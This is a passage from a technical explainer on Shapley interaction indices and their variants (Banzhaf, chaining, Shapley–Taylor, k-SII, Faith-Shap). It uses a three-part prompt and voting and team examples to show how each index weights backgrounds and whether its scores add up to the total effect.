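In general, differentiating once for each member of S gives the expected value of Δ_S v(T), when the outside factors are on with the chosen probabilities. The index sets all these probabilities to the same x and then averages over x. Geometrically, this means integrating the mixed derivative along the diagonal of the cube, from the corner where everything is off to the corner where everything is on:

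I(S) = ∫₀¹ ∂^s g / ∂x_{i₁} ⋯ ∂x_{i_s} (x, …, x) dx

Here i₁ to i_s are the members of S. For A and B, the integral of 20 − 10x is 15. For A and C, the mixed derivative −10b becomes −10x on the diagonal and integrates to −5. The formula also gives Shapley values. For C, the derivative with respect to c alone is 20b − 10ab, which becomes 20x − 10x² on the diagonal and integrates to 10 − 3.33 = 6.67.

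The mixed derivative on the diagonal contains more information than its integral. At x = 0 it is the dividend, and at x = 1 it is the joint effect with every other factor on. For A and B it falls steadily from 20 to 10, so the pair becomes less complementary as the comment becomes more likely to be present.

This curve is a polynomial in x of degree at most n − s, so n − s + 1 points on it are enough to determine it. Those points are hard to get because a part of a prompt cannot be half on. The value of g at x = 1/2, for example, is an average over all coalitions, so we can't measure it in one run. Heidari and Rabusseau therefore measure the model on a limited sample of coalitions, fit a compact multilinear function to the results, and compute the integral from that function. The scores are exact for the fitted function, but their accuracy for the model depends on how well that function fits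 the model.

Heidari and colleagues show that if the fitted function is within ε of the model's output for every coalition, the index of a group of k factors is off by at most 2^k · ε. This is because each joint effect adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, and averaging over backgrounds cannot increase the largest possible error. In the prompt, an error of up to 2 points per score could shift the index of a pair by up to 8 points. The 15 for A and B would still be positive, but the −5 for A and C could have the wrong sign.

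Their paper also goes too far in claiming that the values of a multilinear function at n + 1 points on the diagonal determine the whole function. On the diagonal, the extension for the prompt is 30x + 40x² − 10x³. The coefficient of x² gives the total of the three pairs' dividends, 40, but not their separate values of 20, 0 and 20. Their method avoids the problem because it switches the factors of interest on and off separately at each point.

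### Recovering the dividends

Averaging over backgrounds loses no information if the indices of all groups are kept. The index of the full set equals its dividend, so m(ABC) is −10. The index of A and B is 15 and includes half of that −10, so their dividend must be 15 + 5 = 20. Continuing down to single factors recovers every dividend, and therefore the whole table.

Grabisch and colleagues do this in one step:

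m(S) = Σ_{U ⊇ S} B_{|U|−|S|} · I(U)

The coefficients are the Bernoulli numbers, which start with 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0 and −1/30. For the task description, the formula gives 16.67 − (15 − 5)/2 − 10/6 = 10, which is what A scores alone.

Without the index for A, B and C together, the dividends cannot be recovered. The Shapley values and the pair indices are compatible with any three-way dividend. The dividend of A and B is 15 minus half the three-way dividend, so it could also have any value.

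### Who introduced the index

Fujimoto and colleagues trace the index for pairs to a 1972 paper by Owen, who defined it for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never achieve less by joining. Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda later reached the same formula by a different approach and presented it in Japanese at a 1993 symposium on fuzzy systems in Sapporo.

Murofushi and Soneda worked in multicriteria decision making, where the factors are criteria for judging options and v(S) is the weight of a set of criteria taken together. Two criteria that overlap should weigh less together than the sum of their separate weights. According to Grabisch and colleagues, practitioners agreed that criteria interact but often assumed independence because they had no suitable tool for measuring interaction. Murofushi and Soneda borrowed ideas from multiattribute utility theory, which studies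 preferences among options with several attributes. Marichal and Roubens report that the two interpreted their index as a kind of average of the value added by putting two elements together.

Michel Grabisch extended the index from pairs to groups of any size in 1997. Two years later, he and Marc Roubens gave it an axiomatic foundation. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever considered interaction in cooperative game theory, though they cited Owen's paper for the multilinear extension.

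## Why are backgrounds weighted this way, and what do other weightings give?

The Shapley interaction index gives every background size the same total weight, but other weightings are possible. The task description (A) and the worked example (B) have a joint effect of 10 points with the comment (C) and 20 points without it, so any average lies between 10 and 20, and the weights determine where. With more factors, the weights can also determine whether the score is positive or negative.

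### Weights that depend only on size

The Shapley interaction index belongs to a family of indices with the form

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} p(s, t, n) · Δ_S v(T)

The weights p are never negative and add up to 1 over all backgrounds. They depend only on the group size s, the background size t and the total number of factors n.

Fujimoto and colleagues derive this family from a few axioms. Additivity makes the score a weighted sum of outputs, and symmetry makes the weights depend only on sizes. Two monotonicity axioms require that a group's score is not negative if no joint effect up to its order is negative on any background, which rules out negative weights. The last axiom requires that if a group's members do nothing until all of them are on, and then add the same amount on every background, the group's score is that amount. This makes the weights add up to 1.

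They also prove that every index in the family, like the Shapley index, comes from drawing a shared probability x with which each outside factor is on. For each group size s there is exactly one distribution F_s of x that gives the right weights:

p(s, t, n) = ∫₀¹ x^t (1 − x)^(n−s−t) dF_s(x)

The proof relies on the index being defined for any number of factors, and on scores staying the same when we add a factor that never changes the output. Some weightings that look reasonable fail this second condition, such as always measuring a pair with exactly one other factor on. If we add a factor D that has no effect, we must also count the background where only D is on, which is equivalent to the empty background. The score can then change even though the model's behavior hasn't. No distribution of x gives this weighting. With two outside factors, the probability that exactly one is on is 2x(1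 − x), which is at most 1/2, but this weighting requires it to be 1.

The distribution also determines the weight of each dividend. The dividend of a larger group U counts when all its members outside S are on. If U has u factors, this happens with probability x^(u−s), so the weight of m(U) is the average of x^(u−s).

### Five ways to choose x

Fujimoto and colleagues list the distributions and dividend weights for five indices. The last two columns show what the indices give for the prompt:

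| Index | Probability x that an outside factor is on | Weight of m(U) | Score of A, B | Sum of scores for A, B and C singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | always 0 | 1 if U = S, otherwise 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Shapley | uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/(u − s + 1) | 15 | 60 |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | 1/2^(u−s) | 15 | 62.5 |
| Chaining | density s · x^(s−1) | s/u | 13.33 | 60 |
| Co-Möbius | always 1 | 1 | 10 | 80 |

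The co-Möbius transform is the opposite of the dividend, because it measures the joint effect with every other factor on.

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every background coalition the same weight, as if a fair coin flip determined whether each outside factor is on. For A and B it equals the Shapley index, because their expected joint effect is 20 − 10x and x has a mean of 1/2 under both indices. The two indices can differ when a group has at least two outside factors, because these are on together more often under the Shapley weighting.

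Marichal and Mathonet (2014), in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, give another way to compute the Banzhaf index, which is to find the function of only A and B that best fits the whole table by least squares. This function averages over C, giving scores of 0 for neither part, 10 for A alone, 30 for B alone and 55 for both. The joint effect in this smaller table is 55 − 10 − 30 + 0 = 15.

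Each outside factor can also have its own probability of being on, which is useful if we know how a prompt will be used. For example, if 80% of prompts will include the comment, the expected joint effect of A and B is 20 − 8 = 12. If we don't know the probabilities, we can average over them. Drawing a separate uniform probability for each factor gives the Banzhaf index, while drawing one uniform probability shared by all of them gives the Shapley index.

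The chaining index comes from Marichal and Roubens. All the factors come on in a random order, and the background is the set of outside factors already on when the last member of S comes on. For A and B, the comment is on by then in four of the six orders, so the index is (2 · 20 + 4 · 10)/6 = 13.33. The dividend of a larger group U counts with probability s/u, the chance that the last of its members to come on belongs to S. For single factors, the chaining index is the Shapley value.

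### What singles out the Shapley weighting

Among the indices in this family, efficiency makes the score of each single factor equal to its Shapley value. Efficiency alone does not single out the Shapley interaction index, because the chaining index is also efficient but gives the pair A and B a different score.

Grabisch and Roubens therefore turn their rule for computing the index from smaller groups into a recursive axiom: a group's score must equal the change in the score of its other members when one member is always on instead of always off. Scores for single factors then determine scores for pairs, which determine scores for groups of three, and so on. The chaining index violates this axiom. Its scores for single factors are Shapley values, so the axiom requires a score of 15 for A and B, but the index gives 13.33.

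Within the family, an index satisfies the recursive axiom exactly when x has the same distribution for every group size s. The chaining index fails because its distribution changes with s. The dividend, the Banzhaf index and the co-Möbius transform all satisfy the axiom, so it doesn't distinguish the Shapley index from them. Efficiency for single factors does distinguish it, because it requires the single-factor scores to add up to 60, and the scores of these three indices add up to 30, 62.5 and 80 respectively.

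Grabisch and Roubens show that the Banzhaf index follows from the same axioms if we replace efficiency with 2-efficiency, which requires the scores of two factors to add up to the score they get when merged into one. The worked example (B) and its comment (C) have Banzhaf scores of 37.5 and 7.5, and merging them gives a score of 45. The Shapley value doesn't have this property, so merging two factors can change their total. The Banzhaf values, though, don't add up to what the full prompt achieves.

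Tsai and colleagues argue that the recursive axiom is less natural than Shapley's original ones and only secures a unique answer, possibly by sacrificing other desirable properties. Fujimoto and colleagues also call it technical and "tailor-made", and they replace it with an axiom about partnerships.

A partnership is a group whose members have no effect unless all of them are on. Suppose a worked example consists of a question and an answer, and neither has any effect without the other. Together they add 30 points without the task description and 40 with it. The new axiom, reduced-partnership consistency, requires the interaction score of the question and the answer to equal the score of the whole example treated as one factor. The Shapley value of the whole example is 35, the average of 30 and 40, and the Shapley interaction index of the question and the answer is also 35.

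The axiom applies only to partnerships because the total contribution of any other group also includes what its members add separately. *Union Shapley Value* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) describes a game in which players A and B together make one unit of a good, C and D together make another, and no one else cooperates. If A and B are merged into a single player, that player has a Shapley value of 1, and the same is true if A and C are merged. The interaction index is 1 for A and B but 0 for A and C, because A and C make nothing together.

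Reduced-partnership consistency is easier to accept than the recursive axiom, but Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent given linearity, symmetry and the axiom about groups that always add the same amount. Anyone who rejects the results of one must therefore reject the other or give up one of those three axioms.

The chaining index is a reasonable alternative that scores a partnership as the sum of its members' Shapley values. In the example, the question and the answer each have a Shapley value of 18.33, and their chaining index is 36.67. Fujimoto and colleagues show that two requirements single out this index. One is efficiency, and the other is that a partnership's score must be a fixed multiple of each member's score, where the multiple may depend only on the partnership's size. So we have to choose whether to score two inseparable halves as one factor or as the sum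 of two.

A better defence of the recursive axiom is that it preserves the definition of a joint effect under averaging, so a pair's score still measures how much one factor changes the average contribution of the other. This is a good reason to use the same distribution of x for every group size, but not a reason to make that distribution uniform. The reason to make it uniform is that the scores of single factors then add up to the total, which may not matter to someone who reports only pairs.

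### A team of eleven

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the choice of weights matters much more than in the prompt. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes one unit, but each pair costs p units because the two may not cooperate well. The output is 0 for a team of one or none, and for larger teams it is

v(S) = |S| − p · |S|(|S| − 1)/2

The joint effect of two people depends on how many of the other nine are already there:

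- With no one else, it is (2 − p) − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 − p, because neither can do anything alone.
- With one other person, it is (3 − 3p) − 2(2 − p) + 0 = −1 − p. Either of the two can now make the task possible, so the second to join adds less than the first.
- With two or more others, it is −p, because the task is already possible and only the cost of the pair remains.

For p = 0.1, these joint effects are 1.9, −1.1 and −0.1. There is one background with no one else, there are nine with one other person, and the remaining 502 have at least two. The indices divide their weight as follows:

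| Index | Weight on no others | Weight on one other | Weight on two or more others | Score of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Shapley | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.980 | −0.114 |
| Chaining | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.945 | −0.1 |
| Co-Möbius | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

The Shapley index is 0.19 − 0.11 − 0.08 = 0. The empty background gets a tenth of the weight, enough to cancel the negative joint effects on the other 511 backgrounds. The index in this example is 0.1 − p, so at p = 0.05 it would be positive even though the joint effect is negative on every background except the empty one.

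The Banzhaf index is slightly below −0.1. It gives the empty background, where the effect is 1.9, the same weight as each of the nine one-person backgrounds, where the effect is −1.1, so the nine lower effects outweigh the single higher one. The chaining index gives the one-person backgrounds twice the total weight of the empty background, so the deviations from −0.1 cancel exactly.

Tsai and colleagues think a pair's score should be close to −p, and they consider the Shapley index's zero a flaw. Their own index, whose scores sum to the total, gives −0.091. Their expectation is right for a team that already has at least two other members, but for someone starting a team from nothing, the relevant number is 1.9. The Shapley index's zero is a correct average, although no actual team has a joint effect of zero.

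The Banzhaf index does well here because most backgrounds are the kind Tsai and colleagues have in mind, but it gives very little weight to backgrounds where nearly all or nearly none of the other factors are on. With nine outside factors, backgrounds of three to six factors have 82% of the weight, compared with 40% in the Shapley index. The background with every other factor on has a weight of 1/512, compared with 1/10 in the Shapley index. If we want to explain a complete prompt or photograph, that background is the closest to it.

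### Swapping "on" and "off"

We can describe the same experiment as adding parts to an empty prompt or as removing parts from a full one. To describe it as removal, we swap "on" and "off" for every factor and use the value function w(S) = v(N∖S), where S is the set of missing parts.

To see what this does to a joint effect, take a group S and a set T of other factors that are missing. The outside factors still present are R = N∖(S ∪ T). If a subset L of S is missing too, then the remaining members K = S∖L are present, and the output is v(R ∪ K). Its sign in the alternating sum for w is (−1)^(s−|L|), which equals (−1)^|K|. In the alternating sum for v, the sign of the same output is (−1)^(s−|K|). The two signs differ by a factor of (−1)^s for every K, so

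Δ_S w(T) = (−1)^s · Δ_S v(R)

The swap also turns a background of size t into one of size n − s − t. The Shapley index gives both sizes the same weight, so the swap multiplies the whole index by (−1)^s. Scores of single factors and groups of three change sign, while pair scores stay the same. This holds for any index in which x and 1 − x have the same distribution, including the Banzhaf index.

A dividend has no such symmetry. The swap replaces its empty background with the full one, which turns the dividend into the co-Möbius value, again multiplied by (−1)^s. In the swapped table, the score is 60 with nothing missing, 40 without A, 10 without B and 0 without both, so the dividend of A and B changes from 20 to 0 − 40 − 10 + 60 = 10. The chaining index also changes, from 13.33 to 16.67.

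The difference can be large. In the film-review classifier with ten words and an OR rule, all 1,023 dividends are 1 or −1. After the swap, the output stays at 1 until all ten words are missing, so the only dividend left is −1, for the full set. The Shapley index of any two words is −1/9 in both descriptions.

If we record points lost instead of the score, the sign changes again. Marichal and Mathonet use a similar function, −v(N∖S), which differs from points lost only by a constant. Single factors keep their Shapley values, but the index of A and B becomes −15, so two parts that complement each other in points gained seem to overlap in points lost. Removing A from the full prompt loses 20 points and removing B loses 50, but removing both loses only 60, because their joint gain can be lost only once.

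The Shapley index has this symmetry only if we swap the labels of all the factors at once. Some factors, such as a choice between a formal and a casual tone, have no natural "off" position, so we could swap the labels of just one of them. In the film-review classifier, two words have a joint effect only when the other eight are absent. If we swap the labels for one of those eight, this background has one factor "on" instead of none, and its weight falls from 1/9 to 1/72. The Shapley index of the two words then changes from −1/9 to −1/72, although the classifier is the same. The Banzhaf index is −1/256 under either labelling, because it gives every background the same weight. This is a strong reason to prefer the Banzhaf index when the labels of some factors are arbitrary.

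## Do the interaction scores add up to the total effect?

The scores of the Shapley interaction index do not generally add up to the total effect, v(N) − v(∅). For the prompt with a task description (A), a worked example (B) and a comment on the example (C), the three Shapley values already sum to 60, the full prompt's entire gain over the empty one. The pair scores of 15, −5 and 15 add another 25, and the score for all three parts subtracts 10, so the scores sum to 75.

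### Where the extra points come from

The seven dividends sum to 60, but the index counts most of them more than once. The dividend of a group U with u members enters the score of every non-empty subset S of U, with weight 1/(u − s + 1), where s is the size of S. For example, A and B's joint dividend of 20 adds 10 to each of their Shapley values and 20 to the pair's own index, so it counts twice. The dividend of all three parts adds a third of its value to each Shapley value, half to each pair score and all of it to the three-way score, so it counts 3.5 times.

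| Dividends of | Sum of the dividends | Times counted | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parts | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Pairs | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| All three parts | −10 | 3.5 | −35 |
| All groups | 60 | | 75 |

Across all the scores, the dividend of a group of u factors has a total weight of (2^(u+1) − 2) / (u + 1), which is 186 for a group of ten. The scores for single factors and pairs alone still count a dividend 1 + u/2 times if u is at least 2, and in the prompt they sum to 85. Dividing all the scores by a constant would not correct this in general, because the dividends of groups of different sizes are over-counted by different amounts.

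Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use a vote among n people to show how far the sum of the Shapley interaction indices can be from the total effect. In their example, v is 1 if at least half of the people are in favour and 0 otherwise. The total effect is always 1, but the sum of the indices over all groups diverges as n grows, and its sign keeps changing. For three, five, seven and nine voters, the sums are −1, 7, −33 and 191.

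With three voters, each pair has a dividend of 1, because two votes are enough, and the whole group has a dividend of −2. These sum to 1, which is the total effect. Summing the index's scores counts each pair dividend twice and the whole-group dividend 3.5 times, which gives 6 − 7 = −1. With more voters, the dividends become large and have mixed signs (the one for all nine voters is 70). They cancel when each counts once, but not when the count depends on the size of the group.

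Dhamdhere and colleagues also find it odd that every pair of voters has an index of zero. With three voters, a pair's joint effect is 1 if the third voter is against, since both votes are needed, and −1 if the third is in favour, since either vote is enough. The index averages these two values, so zero is correct.

### Stopping at a maximum order

To make the scores add up, we can choose a maximum order k, score only groups of up to k factors, and require these scores, written σ(S), to satisfy

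Σ_{1 ≤ |S| ≤ k} σ(S) = v(N) − v(∅)

Efficiency for interactions requires the scores of all groups of up to k factors to add up to the total effect. Ordinary efficiency is the case k = 1. If k = n, every group has a score, and the dividends satisfy the requirement. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) computes the dividends for a sentiment model given the review "Her acting never fails to impress", and they sum to the model's output of 0.98. However, ten factors have 1,023 dividends, but only 55 scores if k = 2. When k is less than n, the scores must still account for the dividends of groups larger than k.

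Researchers have proposed three main ways to distribute the dividends of groups with more than k members among groups of up to k members. In all three, a group's score is its own dividend plus some portion of the larger groups' dividends. If no group with more than k members has a nonzero dividend, each score therefore equals the group's own dividend. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves this under suitable choices of value function. For k = 1, all three methods return the Shapley values.

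### Giving the rest to the largest groups

Dhamdhere and colleagues' own index, Shapley–Taylor, leaves the dividends below order k alone. It splits every larger dividend equally among the groups of exactly k factors inside it:

σ(S) = m(S) if |S| < k

σ(S) = Σ_{U ⊇ S} m(U) / (|U| choose k) if |S| = k

Here (|U| choose k) is the number of groups of size k inside U. With k = 2, the prompt's single parts keep their dividends of 10, 20 and 0. The three pairs split the three-way dividend of −10, so their scores are 16.67 for AB, −3.33 for AC and 16.67 for BC. The six scores sum to 60.

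At order k, the Shapley–Taylor score is still an average joint effect. If we switch the factors on in a random order, the background for S is the set of factors that come on before any member of S. The comment comes on before both A and B in two of the six orders, so their score is (4 · 20 + 2 · 10)/6 = 16.67. The chaining index uses the factors outside S that come on before the last member of S, so it gives more weight to large backgrounds than Shapley–Taylor does.

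The extra assumption behind the index is the interaction distribution axiom. It requires that, in the unanimity game of a group U, any smaller group inside U with fewer than k factors scores zero. The other axioms then determine the remaining scores, as in the proof for Shapley values. If U is larger than k, the groups of exactly k factors inside U split the game's total value of 1 equally.

The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. If every part of the prompt is on with the same probability x, the expected score is 30x + 40x² − 10x³. Its slope at x = 0 is 30, the sum of the single scores. The remainder term of the series,

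∫₀¹ (1 − x)(80 − 60x) dx = 30,

is the sum of the pair scores.

### Keeping the index and correcting the smaller groups

Bordt and von Luxburg keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of k factors and correct the scores of smaller groups until the total is right. They call the results n-Shapley values, with n for the maximum order. The Python library shapiq calls them k-SII, which avoids confusion with the number of factors. Bordt and von Luxburg define the scores recursively, adding one order at a time, and written out in full the definition is

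σ(S) = Σ_{U ⊇ S, |U| ≤ k} B_{|U|−|S|} · I(U)

This is the Bernoulli-number formula that recovers the dividends from the indices, cut off at order k. For k = 2, the pairs keep their indices, and each single factor gives up half of the index of every pair it belongs to:

| Part | Shapley value | Half of its pair indices | k-SII score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.67 | (15 − 5)/2 = 5 | 11.67 |
| B | 36.67 | (15 + 15)/2 = 15 | 21.67 |
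| C | 6.67 | (−5 + 15)/2 = 5 | 1.67 |

With the pairs at 15, −5 and 15, the total is 35 + 25 = 60.

For a dividend above order k, the portion that goes to a group S of size s inside U is

Σ_{j=0}^{k−s} B_j · (u − s choose j) / (u − s − j + 1)

At k = 2, each pair receives 1/(u − 1) times the dividend and each single factor receives −(u − 2)/(2u) times it, the values that *InstaSHAP* (2025) tabulates. The pairs together receive u/2 times the dividend, and the single factors' scores cancel the excess. The extra assumption is that groups of size k should have exactly their Shapley interaction index, so any doubts about that index's weighting apply here too.

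The correction can make single scores negative. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider three factors that each add 1 to the output, with a further c added when all three are on. Shapley–Taylor scores each factor 1 and each pair c/3. Under k-SII, each pair gets c/2 and each factor gets 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. (Their paper gives 1 − c/3, but then the scores would not sum to the total effect, 3 + c.) If c is 12, every factor scores −1, although switching a factor on never lowers the output.

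### Choosing the best fit

The third repair, Faith-Shap, is the index that Tsai and colleagues propose. They treat the scores as the coefficients of a polynomial with no terms above order k, and choose the coefficients that reproduce the table most closely. That means minimizing

Σ_S μ(S) · ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, 1 ≤ |T| ≤ k} σ(T) )²

over all coalitions S other than the empty and the full one, where the fit has to be exact. The weight μ(S) is proportional to 1 / [ (n choose s) · s · (n − s) ], with s the size of S. Very small and very large coalitions therefore weigh more than medium-sized ones.

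The scores sum to the total because the fit is exact for the full coalition. The extra assumption is that the scores must come from some weighted fit of this kind. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one such index also satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency for interactions, and these axioms lead to the weights above.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, describe the solution as a dividend plus a correction term:

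σ(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · s/(k + s) · (k choose s) · Σ_{U ⊃ S, u > k} [ (u − 1 choose k) / (u + k − 1 choose k + s) ] · m(U)

Here s is again the size of the scored group. For the prompt with k = 2, only the three-way dividend of −10 is above the limit. Each pair receives half of it and each single part receives −1/6 of it. The scores are 11.67, 21.67 and 1.67 for the parts and 15, −5 and 15 for the pairs, the same as under k-SII. We can see how well they reproduce the table by adding up the scores inside each coalition:

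| Parts switched on | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| From Shapley–Taylor | 10 | 20 | 0 | 46.67 | 6.67 | 36.67 | 60 |
| From k-SII or Faith-Shap | 11.67 | 21.67 | 1.67 | 48.33 | 8.33 | 38.33 | 60 |

Shapley–Taylor matches the value of each single part exactly but is off by 3.33 points on every pair. Faith-Shap is off by 1.67 points on all six coalitions, so its sum of squared errors is half as large, 16.7 instead of 33.3. With three parts, the six coalitions have equal weights, so weighting the errors doesn't change this ratio.

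Which index fits a model best depends on which errors one wants to keep small. Faith-Shap fits all orders of interaction at once. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) proves that the Shapley interaction index of order k is also the best fit for a weighted least-squares problem, but one that uses different weights and builds up the approximation order by order. Kim and Lee's claim that Faith-Shap is the principled choice when fidelity to the model matters, because the alternatives have no such guarantee of optimality, is therefore too strong as a general statement.

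### From three factors to four

With three factors, a pair has only one outside factor, and both k-SII and Faith-Shap give equal weight to the backgrounds with and without it. With four factors and k = 2, the pair weights differ:

| Index | Neither outside factor on | Exactly one on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| k-SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |

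Both k-SII and Faith-Shap compute pair scores by averaging over x, the shared probability that each factor outside the pair is on. k-SII weights all values of x equally, as the Shapley interaction index does, while Faith-Shap uses the density 6x(1 − x), which gives more weight to values near 1/2. The Banzhaf index always sets x to 1/2, so Faith-Shap lies between it and the Shapley interaction index.

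The last column also shows how much of a four-way dividend goes to each pair. Suppose a prompt has four parts and scores 60 points if all of them are present, and nothing otherwise:

| Index | Each single part | Each of the six pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| k-SII | −15 | 20 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | −12 | 18 | 60 |

No part or pair has any effect alone here, so all these scores describe a four-way effect using only singles and pairs. The gap between the indices widens as the group grows. For a dividend of ten factors, the scores of the 45 pairs add up to the dividend itself under Shapley–Taylor, 5 times the dividend under k-SII and about 2.45 times under Faith-Shap. With larger groups, the k-SII total grows without limit, while the Faith-Shap total stays below 3 times the dividend.

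Under all three indices, if we split each pair's score equally between its two members and add the halves to the single scores, we get the Shapley values. Under Shapley–Taylor, for example, A has 10 + (16.67 − 3.33)/2 = 16.67. This follows from symmetry and efficiency, because every member of a group must end up with the same portion of the group's dividend. The indices therefore differ only in how much of each Shapley value they assign to the factor alone and how much to its pairs.

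### Shares and average effects

Whether interaction scores should sum to the total effect depends on how they are interpreted. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes two positions. In game theory, the aim is to divide the proceeds among the players, which the Shapley values already do. The interaction index gives additional information about which players work well together, and it would make no sense to pay two players individually and then again as a pair. In machine learning, however, the aim may be to break a model's behaviour down into direct effects and interaction effects, in which case a group can reasonably have its own part of the total.

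Those who want a breakdown have good reasons to require efficiency. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) calls the original indices "not optimal" for explaining single predictions because they do not sum to the prediction. Tsai and colleagues argue that a fixed total constrains the scores, and that without one they can be hard to interpret, as in the majority vote. A fixed total also gives the scores a scale. Dhamdhere and colleagues report word interactions in film reviews as fractions of the total change in a sentiment model's output, which would mean little if the scores did not add up to that total. For example, the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" has a score of 0.778.

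Even so, these are not shares in the everyday sense, because some scores can be negative, which allows others to exceed 1. In another of their reviews, an interaction has a score of −0.545.

The opposing argument is that interaction indices are average effects, not shares of a total, so they need not add up to one. The index of 15 for A and B measures how much B's presence raises A's average contribution. That fully answers a question about A and B, whether or not it fits into a total with the answers for other groups. Effects of single factors need not add up either. The points lost by removing each part in turn from the full prompt add up to 80, although the prompt scores 60, and all three figures are correct. On this view, the diverging sum in the majority vote shows only that the indices should not be added up.

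Efficiency also makes a group's score depend on the maximum order reported. Under all three repairs, the score of A and B rises to the pair's dividend of 20 when we include the three-way score, whereas their Shapley interaction index is 15 either way. Tsai and colleagues consider it a drawback that the original index ignores the maximum order. It is a drawback for breaking down the total effect, but someone who only wants to know how A and B affect each other would hardly expect the answer to change when three-way scores are also reported.

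Interaction scores can add up to the correct total and still be misleading individually. In the team of eleven, where each pair reduces output by p units, Shapley–Taylor gives every pair a score of 0.1 at p = 0.1, although Tsai and colleagues expect about −0.1. A person working alone produces nothing, so Shapley–Taylor gives each individual a score of zero and divides the team's whole output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. At p = 0.2, the full team's output is zero, so every individual and every pair gets a score of zero, even though any team of two to ten people produces something. Efficiency and the rule for single factors together produce these misleading scores.

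Their second example is a family of eleven whose members can each run a wind turbine. The family already owns one turbine and pays less for each new one when it orders several together. The joint effect of two members is negative if nobody else takes part, because only one of them can have the free turbine, and positive on all 511 other backgrounds. The pair scores are −0.29 under Shapley–Taylor, −0.12 under k-SII and 0.07 under Faith-Shap. All three sets of scores sum to the family's total revenue, so we can't use the total to decide whether the members of a pair help or hinder each other.

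## What can the average hide that the dividends show?

A Shapley interaction index of zero can mean that two factors never interact, or that they interact strongly on every background but with opposite signs. For example, a new prompt might have three parts, A, B and C, with a dividend of 20 for A and B together, −40 for all three, and zero for every other combination. The interaction between A and B is then 20 points without C and −20 points with C, so their index is 20 − 40/2 = 0.

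### What follows from a zero

The zero correctly measures how much B's presence changes A's average contribution. If B is always on, A adds 20 points without C and takes away 20 with C, so A's Shapley value among the remaining parts is zero. If B is always off, A adds nothing with or without C, so its Shapley value is again zero. If C is as likely to be in the prompt as not, A and B therefore have no joint effect on average.

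A and B still need to be tested together. With C off, adding either part alone gains nothing, so someone who tries them one at a time may discard both and miss the 20 points they gain together. With C on, adding either part alone does no harm, but adding both loses 20 points.

A zero index rules out interactions if the joint effect never changes sign across backgrounds. Every background has a positive weight in the index, so effects that never change sign can average to zero only if each one is zero. But we can't determine from the index alone whether the sign changes.

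The other two pairs, A with C and B with C, both have an index of −20. A and C have no joint effect without B and a joint effect of −40 with it. A reader who saw only the three pair scores might instead conclude that C conflicts with A and with B separately, while A and B are independent. The index for all three parts, also −40, would correct this, because it measures how much C changes the joint effect of A and B. With more factors, though, a three-way index is also an average over backgrounds and can hide opposite effects in the same way.

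### One average for each background size

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, split a pair's index by the size of the background. Let I_t(i, j) be the average of Δ_ij v(T) over all backgrounds T with exactly t factors. They call this the multi-order interaction and t its order, although the scored group always has two members. The Shapley interaction index gives every background size the same weight, so it is the plain mean of these averages:

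I(ij) = [ I_0(i, j) + I_1(i, j) + … + I_{n−2}(i, j) ] / (n − 1)

The first average, I_0, is the pair's dividend, and the last is the pair's joint effect when every other factor is on. For the task description and the worked example in the original prompt, these two averages are 20 and 10, with a mean of 15. In the new prompt they are 20 and −20, which cancel.

For a pair among ten factors, averaging by background size reduces 256 joint effects to nine numbers, and effects can still cancel within one size. Suppose a prompt has four parts, with dividends of 20 for ABC, −20 for ABD, and zero for all other groups. A and B then have a joint effect of 20 if C is the only other part on, −20 if D is, and zero otherwise, so the averages for background sizes 0, 1 and 2 are all zero.

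Each average also mixes the dividends of groups of different sizes, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If J_p is the average dividend of the groups that consist of i, j and p other factors, then

I_t(i, j) = Σ_{p=0}^{t} (t choose p) · J_p

because a background of t factors contains (t choose p) sets of p factors. For t = 8, the average dividend of groups with two other factors counts 28 times. A strong joint effect on a large background therefore doesn't require a large group with a strong dividend. Many small dividends of small groups can produce it.

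### The representation bottleneck

In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) measured these averages in trained networks. They found strong interactions on very small and very large backgrounds and weak ones in between, and concluded that networks have difficulty learning interactions of medium complexity.

Their image classifiers were AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, trained on ImageNet, Tiny-ImageNet or CIFAR-10. They divided each image into 16 × 16 patches, treated each patch as a factor, and filled "off" patches with the average pixel value. The output v was the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. They also tested two fully connected networks on tabular data with 12 and 10 factors. To measure the strength at size t, they averaged |I_t(i, j)| over pairs and inputs and divided the result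 by the mean over all sizes. There were too many backgrounds to test, so they used a sample. The strength was usually high for t below 0.1n or above 0.9n, and low near 0.5n. A ResNet-20 showed this pattern throughout its training.

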